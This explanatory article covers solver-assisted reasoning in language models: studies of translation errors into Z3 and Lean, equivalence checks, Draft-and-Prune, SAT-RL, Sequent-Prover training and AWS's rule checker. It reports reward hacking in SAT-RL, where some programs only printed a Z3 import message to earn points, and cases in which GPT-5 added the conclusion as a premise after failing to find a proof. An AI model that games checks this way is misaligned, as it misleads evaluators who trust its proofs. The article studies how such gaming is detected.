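### Tasks where solver use lowers accuracy

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares direct answers with answers Z3 derived from the same model's formulas. The table shows accuracy without and with the solver.

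| Language model | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 88.9% → 94.2% | 94.5% → 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 80.6% → 58.0% | 93.3% → 59.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.2% → 49.4% | 92.5% → 52.0% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 49.0% → 66.6% | 90.1% → 56.3% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 Lite | 40.6% → 75.4% | 90.2% → 73.2% |

On FOLIO, every model did worse with the solver. On ProofWriter, the solver helped the two models that were weakest without it, and it helped o3-mini a little. The study attributes the pattern to translation. ProofWriter states all its premises in short, regular sentences, so its main difficulty is the deduction, which Z3 handles. When a model can already do the deduction, translation mostly adds a chance of error.

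The study also tested ways to detect bad translations. The probabilities that DeepSeek-v3 gave its own output predicted errors poorly. Variation among the programs a model wrote when it formalised the same question several times was a better predictor. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, one measure of this variation ranked a wrong program as more suspicious than a right one 93% of the time. However, that figure is based on only a few errors, because the sample had 100 questions and o3-mini gets only about 6% of ProofWriter questions wrong.

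### Why the solver is no longer an independent reference

SATBench takes its labels from formulas that existed before its puzzles, so the labels don't depend on what the tested model writes. When the model writes the formulas, the verdict depends on how it translates the text. If the solver returns "unsat" for the premises and the negated conclusion, this proves only that the model's formula for the conclusion follows from its formulas for the premises.

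Agreement between the model and the solver is weak evidence that the answer is correct. If a model misreads "only if" as "if", the same misreading can affect both its own answer and the formulas it gives the solver. The solver checks the deduction, which is valuable when the deduction is long, but it doesn't check whether the model read the text correctly.

### Contradictory formulas prove every conclusion

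Suppose a museum's website says: "Visitors pay for entry. Members enter free." Lena is a member and is visiting today. A user asks whether Lena gets a free audio guide, which the website doesn't mention. Readers understand that members are an exception to the first rule, but a language model that translates one sentence at a time might write this:

```
(declare-const visitor Bool)
(declare-const member Bool)
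(declare-const pays Bool)
(declare-const audio-guide Bool)
(assert (=> visitor pays))
(assert (=> member (not pays)))
(assert visitor)
(assert member)
(assert (not audio-guide))
(check-sat)
```

`pays` must be true because Lena is a visitor, and false because she is also a member. The solver prints "unsat", and a system that runs only this query reports that Lena gets a free audio guide. The same premises would also prove that she does not get one.

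One way to catch this is to check the premises without the line about the audio guide. They are still unsatisfiable, so the model's formulas contradict each other. The two-query test also catches it, since both queries return "unsat". An unsatisfiable core can reveal the problem too, because here the four premises form a core by themselves, without the negated conclusion.

The correct translation of the first rule is `(=> (and visitor (not member)) pays)`. With this change, the premises are satisfiable and the audio guide is undetermined.

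Contradictions can also come from less obvious sources, such as the choice of variables. AWS warns users of its rule checker against representing customers with one variable whose value is either "veteran" or "teacher". A customer who is both would make the formulas contradictory, even though the rules don't exclude such a person. AWS recommends a separate true-or-false variable for each category.

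### Errors that leave the formulas consistent

Most translation errors don't create a contradiction. Suppose the museum's text reads "Members enter free. Everyone who enters free gets a badge. Omar entered free." It follows that Omar gets a badge. The text leaves open whether he is a member, because the museum may let other people in free. Let m stand for "Omar is a member", f for "Omar enters free" and b for "Omar gets a badge".

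| Formulas | Premises alone | "Omar gets a badge" | "Omar is a member" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: m → f, f → b, f | sat | follows | undetermined |
| Badge rule omitted: m → f, f | sat | undetermined | undetermined |
| Member rule reversed: f → m, f → b, f | sat | follows | follows |

The premises are satisfiable in all three versions, and the two queries never both return "unsat" for any version. The two faulty versions therefore pass both checks.

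Leaving out a premise can only add cases, so it can turn "follows" into "undetermined" but can never prove something that the full text leaves open. It can also hide a real contradiction in the text. Reversing a rule removes some cases and adds others, so it can prove a conclusion that doesn't follow, as it does in the table when it proves that Omar is a member. With other facts, it could lose a conclusion that does follow.

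Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) list more errors of this kind in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* One is dropping a condition, which would turn "members enter free" into "everyone enters free".

The reversed version also gives the right answer about the badge. An evaluator who asked only that question would score the model as correct, and the solver would supply a valid proof.

### Discarding formulas that allow no answer or several

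A multiple-choice question gives the checker extra information, because exactly one option should be right. Draft-and-Prune (Ni et al.) uses this to filter out faulty programs. Up to 20 times, the language model writes a plan in words and then a program for the solver. The solver tests every option against each program. The method discards a program if the solver finds no correct option or more than one, and chooses the answer by a vote among the rest.

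Checking that exactly one answer option passes catches contradictions and many omissions in the formulas. If the question asks which option must be true, contradictory premises prove all five options. If it asks which could be true, they allow none. A missing premise tends to have the opposite effect, so that no option passes on the first kind of question and several pass on the second.

With 20 programs per AR-LSAT question, GPT-4's accuracy was 45.1% when all working programs voted and 78.4% after the discards. Without the discards, accuracy levelled off at about 45% as more programs were added.

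Some faulty programs still passed the test. In an analysis of 51 questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, the method had discarded every program for 19 of them. For the other 32, at least one program passed but the vote went to a wrong option. In half of those 32, none of the programs that passed was correct.

The method helps stronger models less. On AR-LSAT, it raised DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% to 93.8%, but the newer Kimi-K2.5 scored 95.7% by reasoning in words and 95.4% with the method. Ni and colleagues found that eight of the test's 230 questions have wrong labels and another doesn't match its text, so a perfect reasoner would score only about 96%. The method also can't be applied directly to a question like the one about Lena, because an ordinary question may not have exactly one supported answer.

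### Testing formulas against a reference

If someone has already written a correct formula, a solver can compare the model's version with it. Let F be the reference and G the model's formula. They are equivalent when they are true in exactly the same cases, which means that no case makes one true and the other false. The solver therefore tests

(F ∧ ¬G) ∨ (¬F ∧ G).

If the statement that the two formulas differ is unsatisfiable, they are equivalent. Take the rule "members enter free", with m for "is a member" and f for "enters free". The formulas m → f and ¬f → ¬m pass this test, although they look different. The reversed rule f → m fails, because a member who pays makes m → f false and f → m true. The solver can return this case, which shows where the translation went wrong.

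Sun and Meel used the test to train language models in a system called SAT-RL. The model reads a SATBench puzzle, writes programs for solvers such as Z3 and receives the output before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1 point. A program that runs and uses the assigned solver earns 0.1, and so does an answer in the right format. A formula equivalent to the reference earns as much as a right answer.

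| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | Right answers | Formulas equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| With the equivalence reward | 97.2% | 94.0% |
| Without it | 91.2% | 80.6% |

If both percentages cover the same responses, at least 10.6% of responses without the equivalence reward had a right answer but a wrong formula. Some of the model's programs only imported Z3 and printed a message that the import had worked, which earned the 0.1 points without testing anything. An evaluator who looked only at the 91.2% would have missed this.

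The equivalence test is also weaker on SATBench's unsatisfiable puzzles. All unsatisfiable formulas are equivalent, because none is true under any assignment, so x ∧ ¬x would pass as a correct translation of an unsatisfiable puzzle with 50 conditions. The 94.0% is therefore weaker evidence of good translation on these puzzles than on the satisfiable ones. Comparing the conditions one at a time would avoid this problem.

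### Why a reference formula is rarely available

SATBench's puzzles come with their original formulas and a record of which variable stands for which statement, so a program can match the model's variables to the reference. Contracts, company rules and exam questions have no such formulas or record. Kim and colleagues point out that a model working from ordinary text invents its own predicates, and there is no standard version to compare them with.

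Where people have written reference formulas, those may be wrong too, as many of FOLIO's were. An equivalence test against them can also reject a good translation. If the model adds "dogs are animals" to the premises and the reference omits it, the formulas aren't equivalent, although the argument may need that fact.

Ganguly and colleagues, who built Sequent-Prover, note that equivalence is undecidable in first-order logic, so no procedure can settle every comparison there, even with a perfect reference. In propositional logic a solver can always decide equivalence, but the worst cases are as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable.

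### Training on traces that pass weaker checks

Sequent-Prover's developers had no reference formulas for most tasks, so they selected training examples with other checks. A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, attempted each training problem at least three times, writing SMT-LIB programs and calling Z3. An attempt counted as "Gold" only if it met these conditions:

- The final answer matched the data set's label.
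- The model ended the attempt with an explicit command to finish.
- At least one program ran and received a real verdict from Z3.
- That program was not trivial, and its content came from the problem.

Attempts with the right answer but weak formal support counted as "Silver", and the rest as "Rejected". The student models first learned to imitate the Gold attempts. They then trained on pairs of attempts at the same problem, learning to prefer a Gold attempt to a Silver or Rejected one.

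The developers tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 benchmarks, with four attempts at each. The table compares each model before and after training.

| Model size | Right answers per attempt | All four attempts right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 85.6% → 97.0% | 64.1% → 91.7% |
| 9 billion parameters | 94.8% → 97.7% | 85.8% → 93.4% |
| 27 billion parameters | 99.1% → 99.5% | 97.7% → 98.6% |

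Most of the benefit went to the smallest model, which could often solve a problem but not reliably. The 27-billion-parameter model had little room to improve overall, but training still helped on the harder sets. Its share of ZebraLogic puzzles with four correct attempts rose from 82.5% to 96.5%.

Training also changed how the models used Z3. The share of the smallest model's calls that returned "unsat" rose from 12.3% before training to 35.3% afterwards. Proving that a conclusion follows requires an "unsat" result, so the increase is consistent with a shift towards proving answers.

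These results show that the models reach right answers more often, but they are weaker evidence that the models' formulas match the problems. The check that a program's content comes from the problem matches pieces of text, and the developers describe it as permissive. A reversed rule uses the same words as the correct one, so it can pass. In a separate test on five hard benchmarks, removing the triviality and content checks from training lowered accuracy only from 58.5% to 58.3%.

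An attempt must match the data set's label to be Gold, even when the label is wrong. If a FOLIO label is wrong, an attempt with correct formulas and the correct answer is Rejected, and an attempt with faulty formulas can be Gold if they happen to yield the wrong label.

Many of the 37 benchmarks also test knowledge, for example with trivia and medical questions. On a medical question, the model writes the fact as a premise, and Z3 can check whether the answer follows from it but can't confirm the fact itself.

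### When the conclusion becomes a premise

In the extreme case, the model adds the conclusion as a premise. The proof is then valid and the formulas may be consistent, but this doesn't show that the conclusion follows from the text. Kim and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 do this. The models translated 303 logic problems into the language of the proof assistant Lean and tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks each proof but accepts whatever premises the model declares.

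Kim and colleagues found no systematic exploitation when a model wrote the formulas and the proof together. Models told to prove an answer that didn't follow mostly reported failure. When they could freely answer "true" or "false", they were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Some mistakes remained, in which Lean accepted a proof of an answer that disagreed with the label. Claude Opus 4.5, another language model, judged 124 of these and found the formulas faithful in 95. A valid proof from faithful formulas can't reach a wrong answer, so in each of those 95 cases either the label is wrong or the judge missed a translation error.

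Kim and colleagues got different results when they split the work into two stages, in which the model first wrote the formulas and then had to prove the conclusion without changing them. In the second stage, GPT-5 added premises in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the judge classified, 59 were the conclusion itself. On problems where GPT-5 added premises in some runs but not others, the runs with added premises took more attempts on average, which suggests that it added them after a proof had failed. Comparing the formulas from the two stages exposes every such addition.

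DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the formulas in the second stage, but it made errors in the first. In one problem, one premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most in the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an unstated rule that the country that won the most medals in an event's host city won the most at that event. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as a premise, though it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, which made the proof trivial, and its answer of "true" matched the label.

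Comparing the stages could not catch this, because the formulas never changed. The judge missed it too. Both models date from 2025 and the study covers only 303 problems, so it doesn't show how often current models do this.

### Amazon's rule checker

AWS's rule checker combines language models with a solver in the same way. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (AWS, 2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow a company's rules. The technical documentation limits this guarantee to the solver's part and warns that the translation into formulas may contain errors.

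In the AWS product, language models first translate a document, such as a staff handbook, into formal rules. A report links each rule to the sentences behind it so that an expert can check it. Later, when the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and the answer. The product checks whether their translations are equivalent, which needs no reference formula, and uses the share of models that agree as a confidence score. If the score falls below the customer's threshold, the product returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS and the competing translations.

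Checking whether translators agree catches errors that only some of them make, but misses errors they all make. All the translators work from the same list of variables and descriptions, so a vague description can mislead them all. Suppose the parental-leave rule requires more than 12 months of service, and the variable for it is described only as "how long the employee has worked". An employee writes that they have been there for two years. If every translator records 2 instead of 24, the translations agree, but the solver does not find that the employee qualifies. AWS recommends a description that gives the unit and tells the translator to convert years to months.

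The product reports contradictions as IMPOSSIBLE, so a case like Lena's would not pass as proved. Omissions are harder to catch. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the rules have no variable for whether a note is genuine, the product may report the claim as VALID. It will probably also list "fake doctor's note" among the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat such parts as a warning.

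The checks only return findings, and the customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more details. AWS also advises customers to write test questions with expected results and run them before release. These tests give the customer a reference that doesn't depend on the translators, but only for the questions they cover.
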